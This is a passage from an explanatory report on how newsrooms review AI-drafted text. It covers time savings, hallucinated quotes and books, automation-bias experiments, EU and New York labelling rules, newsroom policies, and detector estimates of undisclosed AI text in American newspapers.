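| **Saved by the reporter** | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
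| Editor's look | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| **Saved if the editor's look is extra work** | −1.3 | 1.1 | 3.5 |

At 18 stories a day, the middle estimate is that the whole newsroom saves about 47 minutes. If the editor would not have checked a version written by a person, the saving drops to about 20 minutes, and under the least favourable figures the newsroom loses 23 minutes. The check is probably worth having, but it will not save enough to pay for another reporter.

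Trattner attributes the short checking time to the reviewer having written the story and already knowing what the right answer looks like. The errors fit this explanation. Short versions that need a fix usually have clumsy grammar or leave out what the reporter considers the most important point, and an editor who hadn't worked on the story could easily miss that omission. The one-in-ten figure covers only faults that were noticed, so it excludes missing points that the reporter also overlooked. The task is also easier than reviewing the Eastmere draft, because the reporter has already chosen the facts and the frame and only has to check that the summary keeps them.

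*Bergens Tidende*'s editor said the summaries "almost never" contained invented facts. Johanna Johansson, at Schibsted's central AI unit, said invented facts were "surprisingly common", but she was talking about AI-generated content in general. Trattner thinks both can be right.

Review takes more work when the reviewer has to reconstruct the material. Trattner cites a survey of 3,200 employees at large companies in which rework took up nearly 40% of the time AI had saved, though these were self-reports about longer documents. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and superfluous details in AI drafts can mean more editing for doctors.

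*Fjell-Ljom* has used AI on hundreds of stories since January 2026, for tasks that include summarising documents and writing first drafts. In *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*, its editor-in-chief, Vold, and a colleague (2026) describe asking a model to summarise the minutes of a meeting. Several times the summary contained quotations, although the minutes had none. The quotations were roughly right in content, but nobody had said those words. An editor who only approves such a summary would probably like the quotations because they make it livelier. Adding a step in which the model checked the quotations in its own answer reduced the problem. For Eastmere, ordinary text search could do much of this checking by looking for every quoted phrase in the transcript.

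Some faults are matters of news judgment rather than accuracy. The newsletter News Machines lists errors made by VGX, a VG product that uses AI, which VG's editor showed to other newsroom leaders. In one case, the system treated an item about a minor Swedish celebrity as breaking news. Each fact in the item could have been correct, so a reviewer would have had to ask whether it deserved that prominence.

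### Two agencies' chatbot logs

In *Developing Story*, Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024) examined how much journalists change AI output on an ordinary day, which managers' estimates can't show. They searched WildChat, a public collection of 650,000 conversations from people who had free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and identified journalists at two news agencies, one covering an area of southern California and the other a small Mediterranean country. They matched 148 requests to 111 published articles. Most of the requests (83%) were for a whole article, and both agencies typically published within a day.

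To compare drafts with articles, Brigham and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Their version divides the length of that series by the length of the AI draft. Suppose the draft and the published sentence are:

> **Draft:** Eastmere's council voted on Tuesday to sell the town's farmland.

> **Published:** Eastmere's council voted 4–3 to sell farmland on Tuesday.

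The longest series of words in both sentences is "Eastmere's council voted to sell farmland". That is six of the draft's ten words, so the score is 0.6. "On Tuesday" is also in both sentences, but it doesn't count because the editor moved it. The median score at the two agencies was 0.62.

Brigham and colleagues conclude that the journalists did little editing before publication. That is plausible, and in one case they found an AI headline that the agency had published unchanged. But the score can't prove how much review took place:

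- A journalist who checks every line of an accurate draft and finds nothing wrong will leave it as it was and get a score of 1.
- The score ignores additions. A reporter could put 300 words of new reporting after the draft without lowering it.
- Drafts and articles can share wording because both follow the same press release.
- The researchers found the articles by looking for text very similar to the drafts. They would have been less likely to find articles that journalists had rewritten heavily, which pushes the median up.

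The figures also cover only two small outlets and models that are now old.

Reviewing the output could not fix some problems in the prompts. One journalist pasted in a whole WhatsApp conversation that included a source's phone number and details of their children's health. Even if the published article left these details out, they had already reached the company behind the model and a public dataset. Another journalist told the model to write a new article from another outlet's report without making the borrowing obvious, and so would probably not have rejected the draft for hiding it.

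### Automation bias

Automation bias, or trusting a computer's output too much, can also make reviewers miss obvious faults. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes two errors that result from it. People may accept something wrong that the AI has produced, or fail to notice a problem that the AI did not raise. An Eastmere editor who lets the water figure through makes the first error, and one who never wonders about Halden Data's record, because the draft doesn't mention it, makes the second. Suspicion of AI can also distort judgement. In a German experiment that the same paper cites, evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated.

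*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured how well people check AI suggestions with the source in front of them. In the experiment, 2,784 online workers saw tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure that an AI had supposedly read from it. Participants corrected 82% of the figures with a simple slip, such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or year. They corrected only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for which figure counted, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Reviewers can therefore miss false statements even when they can check them against the source. An editor checking the Eastmere tax figure would easily spot $31 million but might accept a sentence that confused the appraised value with the sale price.

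Participants who were sceptical of AI did better, mainly because they overlooked fewer errors. Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants made no difference. When participants had to supply the correct figure after rejecting one, they rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy didn't suffer. An editor who must rewrite whatever they reject is similarly tempted to let a passable sentence stand.

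Two other experiments used tasks with no single right answer, as in much editing. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to say which themes came up in excerpts from community conversations. Those who saw an LLM's suggestions gave answers significantly closer to the model's and were more confident in them, but they were not faster. They spent 66 to 91 seconds on each excerpt, depending on the dataset, the model and how the screen presented the suggestions, compared with 54 to 72 seconds for people without suggestions. An extra question about the suggestions may account for some of the difference.

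Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, had 124 people judge the political leaning of news articles before and after seeing an AI's label and its reasons. Participants became more confident whether or not the label matched the usual rating of the publisher. The odds that they changed their minds were about three times as high with detailed explanations as with brief ones. If one person in ten switched after a brief explanation, one in four would switch after a detailed one. A paragraph justifying the model's choice of facts could therefore make an editor less likely to question that choice.

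Online workers have little at stake, so these results may overstate the problem in newsrooms. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four, all of which tested experts on tasks that suited their work. But most of the doctors in Biro's study, who were also experts, let errors through.

The closest newsroom evidence comes from a student newsroom. In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025) followed five student journalists for 14 weeks as they turned local news stories into short videos, using an AI tool that suggested characters and scripts. The editor, who was one of the researchers, found 15 major and 19 minor problems in the students' first versions. The AI had introduced 11 of the major problems and 15 of the minor ones, and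 the students had accepted all 26.

The students made 20 of their 26 videos with the tool, so these shares do not show that AI caused more problems than unaided writing would have. They do show how many problems a reviewer can accept. The students spoke the lines on camera, including "a little bird told me" in place of a source. When asked why, they typically said that it had seemed OK. The most common major problem was a tone so positive that the news sounded like advertising. In a shorter study, two professional television journalists also accepted poor suggestions.

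Knowing the material can help a journalist reject an unsuitable tone. One student, who had written the original article about domestic abuse, saw that the tool's playful scripts clashed with it and wrote her own script. The editor still had to catch problems that the students had accepted. The students improved with practice, and by the end two of them produced videos that needed no changes.

Another way to reduce the bias is to have the person write first. In *AnchoredAI* (2025), writers revised their own drafts with AI comments attached to specific passages or with similar help in a chat window. Those who got attached comments pasted in fewer words and changed less of their text, and their revisions were about as good. But *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that models changed the meaning of finished essays even when asked only to correct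 the grammar. In a separate experiment, heavy use of an LLM led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question.

### Choosing a review design

Most newsrooms can't redo every choice, so they have to decide who checks what.

| Design | Best at | Weak at |
|---|---|---|
| The author checks the AI version | Missing points and distorted facts | Gaps in the author's own reporting |
| A second model checks first | Added or altered statements, in every item | Missing facts, and leanings that both models share |
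| An editor spot-checks a sample | Estimating how often faults occur | Faults in all the items outside the sample |
| The draft links each claim to its source | False statements | Facts that the draft left out, which have no link |

Author checks take little time and suit summaries of finished stories. They suit the Cleveland rewrite desk less well, because its reporters get back a full article they did not write. The student newsroom case suggests that a second reader is worth the extra minute or two for checking tone and framing.

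Spot checks are easy to overrate. If one in ten of 200 items needs a fix, an editor who reads 20 at random will find about two and leave about 18 for readers. If only one item contains a serious error, there is a one in ten chance that it will be in the sample. The sample is still useful because it lets the newsroom estimate the error rate and notice if it doubles after a supplier changes the model. *Fjell-Ljom* avoids unannounced changes by running its model on its own computer, but its editors admit that they haven't yet built a fixed set of tests to repeat whenever they change a model or prompt.

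Source links save time, especially with long documents, but they lead the reviewer only to passages that the model used. Marking the unused passages would help too. For Eastmere, the screen might show that the draft uses three of the ten notes, and an editor could read the other seven in half a minute. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a similar aid that shows the reviewer both unsupported claims and omissions. With a 200-page planning document, nearly everything would be unused, so the software would have to rank the gaps. In a blinded review of 25 hospital admissions, Lin and colleagues' program, which ranks gaps, found 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline that relied on an LLM throughout.

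All these designs depend on reviewers who know what to look for. In *KI-mentorene har rundet 60 redaksjoner*, Silvola (2026) interviewed two AI mentors who had met 510 journalists in more than 60 mostly small Norwegian newsrooms. One of them, John Inge Johansen, said that many of the journalists did not know how confident a model's invented claims can sound. Inexpert review can even add errors. In *Advarer mot enkel KI-kontroll i gravejournalistikk*, Aarli-Grøndalen (2026) describes how the Norwegian broadcaster NRK worked with foreign media and researchers to investigate the loss of natural land in Europe, using AI and satellite images. Anne Linn Kumano-Ensby, one of the investigation's leaders, said that human checks of the AI's results had introduced so much noise that the team had to clean it up, and that journalists need to understand the method to check its results.

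Before opening the draft, an editor can also write down the two or three facts the story must contain and how it should begin. For the Eastmere story, those facts might be the vote, the price and the company's jobs record. This takes about a minute and gives the editor something to compare the draft with. It may not be enough, because participants in Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues' experiment also recorded their own judgement first, and some still changed it when the AI disagreed.

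## Who answers for the story and what readers are told

Some faults will reach readers whatever kind of review a newsroom uses, and someone then has to answer for them. Editorial responsibility is the duty of a named person or organisation to answer for what it published, in court, to a press council or to readers. It is easy to confuse with writing the story, making the choices in it, or telling readers how it was produced.

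Suppose the Eastmere paper prints the wrong water figure under the reporter's byline. A model wrote the sentence, and nobody intended the error. Readers will assume the reporter wrote it, although the reporter's notes had the correct figure. The editor decided to publish. If Halden Data complains, the company that owns the paper has to print the correction, and pay if the complaint ends in court. Newspapers divided these roles among different people long before AI. For example, an aide unknown to readers may write an opinion article that appears under a senator's name.

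Disclosure means telling readers that AI was used and for what. Readers who saw the line "AI helped to produce this article" would learn something about the water sentence, but not whom to ask for a correction, and the line wouldn't excuse the mistake. A publisher can also take responsibility for every word without disclosing its use of AI.

The consequences of publishing a false story depend on who objects to it. In the United States, a council member who sues for libel has to prove that the paper knew a statement was false or had serious doubts about it. An editor who approved an AI model's invented accusation without questioning it might therefore be safer in court than one who had doubts and published it anyway, although judges also count deliberately avoiding the truth as recklessness. A private person would usually have to prove only carelessness. A press council can demand a correction,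 and readers can cancel their subscriptions.

### When European publishers must label AI text

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, in *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires organisations to disclose when they have used AI to generate or alter text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Apart from an exception for law enforcement, they are exempt only if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

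This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, the date Barata Mir (2025) gave in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems*. The Omnibus, a later package of amendments, did not change the labelling of news text. It changed only one of the Article 50 duties, and according to the law firm Ropes & Gray only for systems already on the market. The duty to label news text falls on the employer, because the European Commission does not treat journalists who work under a company's instructions as separate users of the system. A manager who avoided writing an AI policy so that individual reporters would carry the blame, as one in China did, could not shift this duty to them that way.

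Most of the detail is in guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued in July. In one example, which could apply to Eastmere, a newspaper's website carries an AI summary of an article about a town council's recent decision. The newspaper has to label the summary unless somebody has reviewed it.

The guidelines define human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by people who know the subject, with fact-checking as the minimum. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and does so in practice. Correcting the grammar, having a written policy, running an automated check, or approving a text without engaging with it is not enough. If an AI tool makes a substantive change after the editor signs off, the exception no longer applies. The publisher should also make it easy to find out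 who is responsible and how to contact them.

Of the three kinds of review, checking a draft against the sources is enough, but merely approving it is not. The time spent on a review doesn't reliably show which kind took place, since reporters can check a summary of their own article in seconds.

The legal minimum for fact-checking doesn't cover missing facts, so an editor could publish the Eastmere summary that leaves out the company's jobs record, with no label, and still comply with the law.

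The larger difficulty is proving that an editor reviewed an article, since one checked for ten minutes looks the same as one nobody opened, and neither carries a label. The Commission lets news publishers rely on their existing editorial processes, which is reasonable for a magazine with fact-checkers but lenient for a site where an editor only takes a quick look. The exception will probably be meaningful only where a publisher can show who reviewed a draft, which sources they opened and what they changed. A newsroom could log this in less time than the review takes.

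There is still a good case for the exception. If every article using an AI transcript or a translated quotation carried a label, readers would soon stop noticing the labels. Newspapers have also never listed what their copy editors did.

A site can also meet one condition without the other. At Redazione Zero, the Italian site where agents choose the stories without the publisher's advance approval, the publisher plainly answers for the site, so the second condition is easy to meet. The first requires a person to examine a story before it goes out; otherwise the site has to label its public-interest stories. European media law complicates the second condition because it defines editorial responsibility as effective control over the selection and organisation of a publication's content. Under the guidelines, the AI Act's term should be read in line with that definition. An owner who has written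 a charter and then left the agents to it controls selection in general, but not in any particular case.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies the lower figure applies. A local paper with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000.

### New York's bill

New York's legislature passed its own labelling bill in June 2026, by 53 votes to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly, as The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026) reports. The final text, the New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), would require a conspicuous notice at the top of any news content accessible in the state that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created".

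The bill exempts content that is eligible for copyright registration, but it has no exception for human review. American copyright protects only what a person created, but the Copyright Office will register a work that mixes human and AI text if the applicant disclaims the AI's part. An article might therefore qualify if an editor has added a few original paragraphs. If courts read the exemption that way, it would cover a large share of AI-assisted journalism.

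The European exception depends on how an article was checked and the New York exception on how it was written, so the same article could qualify for one and not the other. The New York column is an interpretation of the bill that no court has tested.

| What happens to an AI-drafted story | European Union | New York, if the bill becomes law |
|---|---|---|
| The site publishes it as generated | Label | Label |
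| An editor corrects only the grammar | Label | Label |
| An editor checks every fact and changes nothing | No label | Label |
| An editor rewrites half of it without checking the facts | Label | Probably no label |

Earlier versions of the bill, preserved in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025), had sections on the oversight of AI systems, workplace protections and telling news workers about AI. The current version omits all three, so a publisher could comply by labelling everything without reviewing any of it.

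Penalties would be $1,000 for a first offence and $5,000 for each later one. Alaska News, which publishes about 20 local items a day, is accessible in New York. If a site that prolific left a day's output unlabelled and a court counted each item separately, the penalties would total $96,000. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction.

Press-freedom groups worry more about that power than about the fines. In the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press says the bill would make news organisations label their work with the government's preferred message, and that officials could use such a power against coverage they dislike. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, objected to the word "substantially" because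 it is unclear whether help with research or grammar would count. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, the journalists' union, supports the bill because newsrooms can change their own AI rules whenever they like and nobody can enforce them. He is right about the rules, but the bill no longer requires oversight, so it would enforce only labelling.

Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto the news bill. On 20 November she vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users that answers may be inaccurate. According to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026), she thought that bill was too broad and possibly unconstitutional, partly because it covered artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. The news bill is narrower, but news reporting has at least as strong a claim to free-speech protection.

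### Rules that newsrooms write for themselves

Elsewhere, news organisations set their own rules, according to CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026). The Reuters Institute found three broad approaches. In some newsrooms, journalists use tools like ChatGPT without any policy, often because nobody has time to write one. Others have guidelines, a committee and human review. A few large organisations, including the BBC and the Finnish broadcaster Yle, have built more formal structures.

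Most written rules make people responsible for each story. Reuters told its staff in 2023 that anyone whose name is on a story is responsible for ensuring it meets the agency's standards, however it was produced. *Core principles*, from the Oregon public broadcaster OPB, also holds journalists responsible for every story, but it states that AI "does not make editorial decisions". That can fairly describe who approves a story, but a newsroom that also believes it about AI drafts has little reason to look for the choices the model made.

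*Section 3*, the accuracy section of the BBC's editorial guidelines, makes a senior editorial figure accountable for overseeing the deployment and continuing use of any AI, and that person must take advice before deploying it. So somebody answers for the tool as well as for each story. This matters most for software that ranks or filters, because a story that nobody saw has no byline and no editor. At the BBC there would at least be a person to ask why such software was set up as it was. The guidelines also require human oversight and editorial approval, according to *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*, a trade-press report in Broadcast.

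In its 2023 principles, the Guardian allowed significant AI-generated elements only with a specific benefit, human oversight and a senior editor's explicit permission, and promised to be open with readers about them. *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools* describes the later introduction of compulsory AI training for all staff and of in-house tools built to match the paper's editorial standards. The Guardian's *Editorial Code of Practice* (2026), amended in March, builds on the Editors' Code, the common standard for most British newspapers. The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) enforces the Editors' Code, but the Guardian isn't a member and handles complaints itself.

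IPSO applies its code to its members' AI material as it does to anything else they publish. IPSO's *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* leaves responsibility with the publisher, who should act quickly when an inaccuracy comes to light. Readers can complain about AI-generated content or sources as they would about any other breach. The Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which Reporters Without Borders published in 2023, similarly holds media outlets accountable for everything they publish. An outside body gives readers somewhere to take a complaint when the newsroom decides that it followed its own rules.

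### Three failures and who answered for them

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* carried a summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Ten of them did not exist, though the list credited them to real authors such as Isabel Allende. A freelancer had used an AI tool and had not checked its output. He was working for King Features, a Hearst company that sells ready-made pages to newspapers. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* ran the same material.

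The model made up the books, the freelancer passed them on, and King Features sold the pages. No editor in the *Sun-Times* newsroom read them. Everyone involved could assume someone else had checked the 15 titles, though looking them up would have taken about five minutes. King Features dropped the freelancer. The *Sun-Times*, which had written none of it, apologised, removed the supplement from its digital edition and told subscribers they would not be charged for it. It seems right that the newspaper took responsibility, since readers had bought the *Sun-Times* and had no reason to have heard of King Features, but only the freelancer, at the bottom of the chain, lost work.

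A few months later, *Wired* retracted a feature about couples who marry inside the video game Minecraft, after its editors concluded that the freelance author, "Margaux Blanchard", had invented it with AI. *Business Insider* removed essays under the same name. *Wired* explained publicly that two AI detectors had rated the text as probably human, and that the story had skipped the magazine's usual fact-check and a senior editor's reading. The magazine could not trace the author, so the byline did not identify anyone who could answer for the story. The editors answered for it instead, and their explanation gave readers more information than a correction would have.

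Politico's 2024 union contract with its journalists requires 60 days' notice and bargaining before the company brings in AI tools that materially change people's jobs, and human oversight of AI used in newsgathering. In November 2025, an arbitrator found that the company had launched two AI products without either. One posted live summaries of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate at the top of the homepage. The summaries bypassed the normal publishing system, and no one edited them or corrected their factual errors and missing context. The other product generated 500-word reports for paying subscribers, which cited journalists' bylined work and contained what the arbitrator called "glaring errors". NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) gives the union's account.

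The software chose the facts and nobody checked them. The reports gained credibility by citing reporters who had no say in how the software used their work. Politico had to answer to its own staff under a labour contract, though a press council could have ruled on the errors. Chief executive Goli Sheikholeslami and editor-in-chief John Harris said they respected the decision, Press Gazette reports. In 2026, after months of negotiation, Politico agreed to close both products, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

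A contract like this has an advantage over a newsroom policy because management cannot rewrite it alone. Rottman thinks union negotiations have produced the strongest AI rules in newsrooms. But the contract protects readers only indirectly. The union can bring a case because the tools affect its members' work, and a paper without a union, like most small-town papers, has nobody to bring one.

Kaitlin Durbin's complaint in Cleveland is about the reverse situation. If an AI-generated article did run under her name without her knowledge, the byline made her look responsible for a story she had never seen.

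### How much AI text newspapers publish without saying so

The failures that became public are a small part of what newspapers publish with AI. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used the commercial AI detector Pangram to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. It flagged 9.1% of them, 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI text.

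The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It was 8.0% in English and 31.0% in other languages, mostly Spanish. Weather was the most automated subject, and war and crime were among the least.

Across the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.56% of opinion pieces from that summer and 0.71% of news articles. Guest writers, including politicians, executives and scientists, wrote most of the flagged opinion pieces, and the papers' regular columnists wrote very few. Editors have far less control over how a guest writes. Guests who used to rely on an aide may also see little difference in relying on a chatbot, and newspapers seldom told readers about the aides.

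The researchers checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only 7 disclosed the use of AI. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 had a policy that allowed it, and 2 banned AI-generated content.

All of this rests on a detector, and two of the paper's authors, Bradley Emi and Max Spero, are the founders of Pangram Labs, which sells it. The company benefits if people think that AI text is common and that Pangram can find it. Its own figure for false alarms on news text, 0.001%, deserves little weight for that reason. But the paper contains better checks:

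- Of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when almost nobody had such tools, Pangram flagged five, or 0.10%. At that rate it would have wrongly flagged about 170 of the summer's articles, around 1% of the 17,059 it flagged.
- An outside evaluation put the rate of false alarms at 0.08%.
- Among a set of reporters whose earlier work the researchers also tested, the flagged share rose from about zero before 2023 to over 40% in 2025. Their natural style can hardly explain that.
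- A rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with 98.4% of the "human" labels in a test on 1,000 articles, and with 78.4% of the "AI" labels.

If that last test is representative, GPTZero alone would have flagged about 0.784 × 9.1% + 0.016 × 90.9%, or 8.6% of the articles. That is almost the same total as its competitor's 9.1%, although the two tools disagree about many individual articles. False alarms matter more where the flagged share is tiny. Subtracting 0.10 percentage points from both national figures to allow for them raises the opinion-to-news ratio from 6.4 to about seven, so the finding about opinion pieces still holds.

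The 9.1% is thus a fair estimate of how much text in those papers showed signs of AI writing, though it may be low, since *Wired*'s experience suggests that detectors also miss some. Detectors can't show what AI did or whether an editor checked the text. A mixed article could contain an AI translation, one polished paragraph, or a quotation that a source wrote with a chatbot, as in a human-written story the researchers examined from a Californian paper. Under the European rule, many of the 193 articles that didn't disclose AI use might have needed no label.

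The researchers reviewed 100 published articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human. They found at least one unsupported or false claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second, which suggests that much of the AI text was not thoroughly checked. Some of the gap may come from differences in outlet and subject, because AI text is concentrated in small papers that have fewer people to check articles.

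### What a label does to readers' trust

Russell and colleagues cite Pew Research Center surveys in which 76% of Americans considered it important to be able to tell whether text is AI-generated, and 56% said they would have less confidence in a news article that AI wrote. They also cite a 2025 survey in which 19% of people were comfortable with AI-generated news and 30% with news that mixed human and AI work.

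Experiments suggest that readers trust a story less when they are told AI wrote it. Longoni and colleagues (2022), in *News from Generative AI Is Believed Less*, found that people were more likely to rate a headline as inaccurate if they thought an AI had written it, even when the headline was true. Toff and Simon (2025) showed Americans real AI-generated news articles with and without a label saying so. People trusted the labelled ones less, though they did not rate them as less accurate or less fair. The drop was mostly among readers who trusted the news and knew more about journalism.

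Most of the loss of trust disappeared when Toff and Simon's label came with a list of the article's sources. Altay and Gilardi (2024) also found that an AI label lowered belief in headlines, though only about a third as much as labelling them false. They traced the effect to readers' assumption that AI had written everything without supervision. A vague label may therefore reduce trust more than an exact one, because readers assume the worst.

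The BBC's *Guidance* (2025) on AI already points in this direction. It asks staff to consider explaining how and why they used AI, as well as the fact that they did. Further advice from the BBC (2026) is more practical, and separates direct disclosure, which people see along with the content, from indirect disclosure in credits or a website's terms. Direct disclosure is compulsory if the use of AI could materially mislead the audience. For an AI-drafted story on the Eastmere sale, an exact label might be:

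> An AI tool wrote the first draft of this story from our reporter's notes. The reporter checked each figure against the council's papers, which are linked below. The news editor is responsible for the story and answers requests for corrections.

This label covers all the roles that a plain "AI-assisted" leaves out. It would be untrue if the reporter hadn't checked the figures, so the newsroom has a reason to make sure the check happens. No experiment has tested a label quite like it, and many readers would skip it. Russell and colleagues also cite research in which labels did little to make AI text less persuasive. A reader could know that an AI drafted the item about 60 jobs and still think the sale was a good deal.

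The bigger obstacle is that few other publishers disclose their use of AI. If 9.1% of articles contain AI text and 3.5% of those carry a notice, an article without a notice still has an 8.8% chance of containing AI text, so the absence of a notice is almost no evidence that AI wasn't used. Meanwhile, the few publishers who do disclose lose trust to competitors who use the same tools without saying so. The best argument for a legal duty to disclose is that it could remove this disadvantage, provided that publishers can't avoid it by claiming a review that never took place.

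Labels are most common on stories where they do the least harm to readers' trust. Advance Publications, which owns the Cleveland site, discloses that it uses AI for weather reports, and the detector flagged 81% of its weather articles. Few readers will think worse of a forecast because software wrote it from the data. A label on a council story would tell readers more, but would probably also reduce their trust more.

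None of these labels covers the choice of stories. Article 50(4) applies to text that AI generated or altered, so it does not require a European editor to tell readers that software ranked the morning's leads. The BBC's transparency rule also covers AI that presents or distributes content, so it would presumably apply to a homepage that software arranges. But readers would learn only about the order of the published stories, not about an email that a filter had put at the bottom of the inbox.
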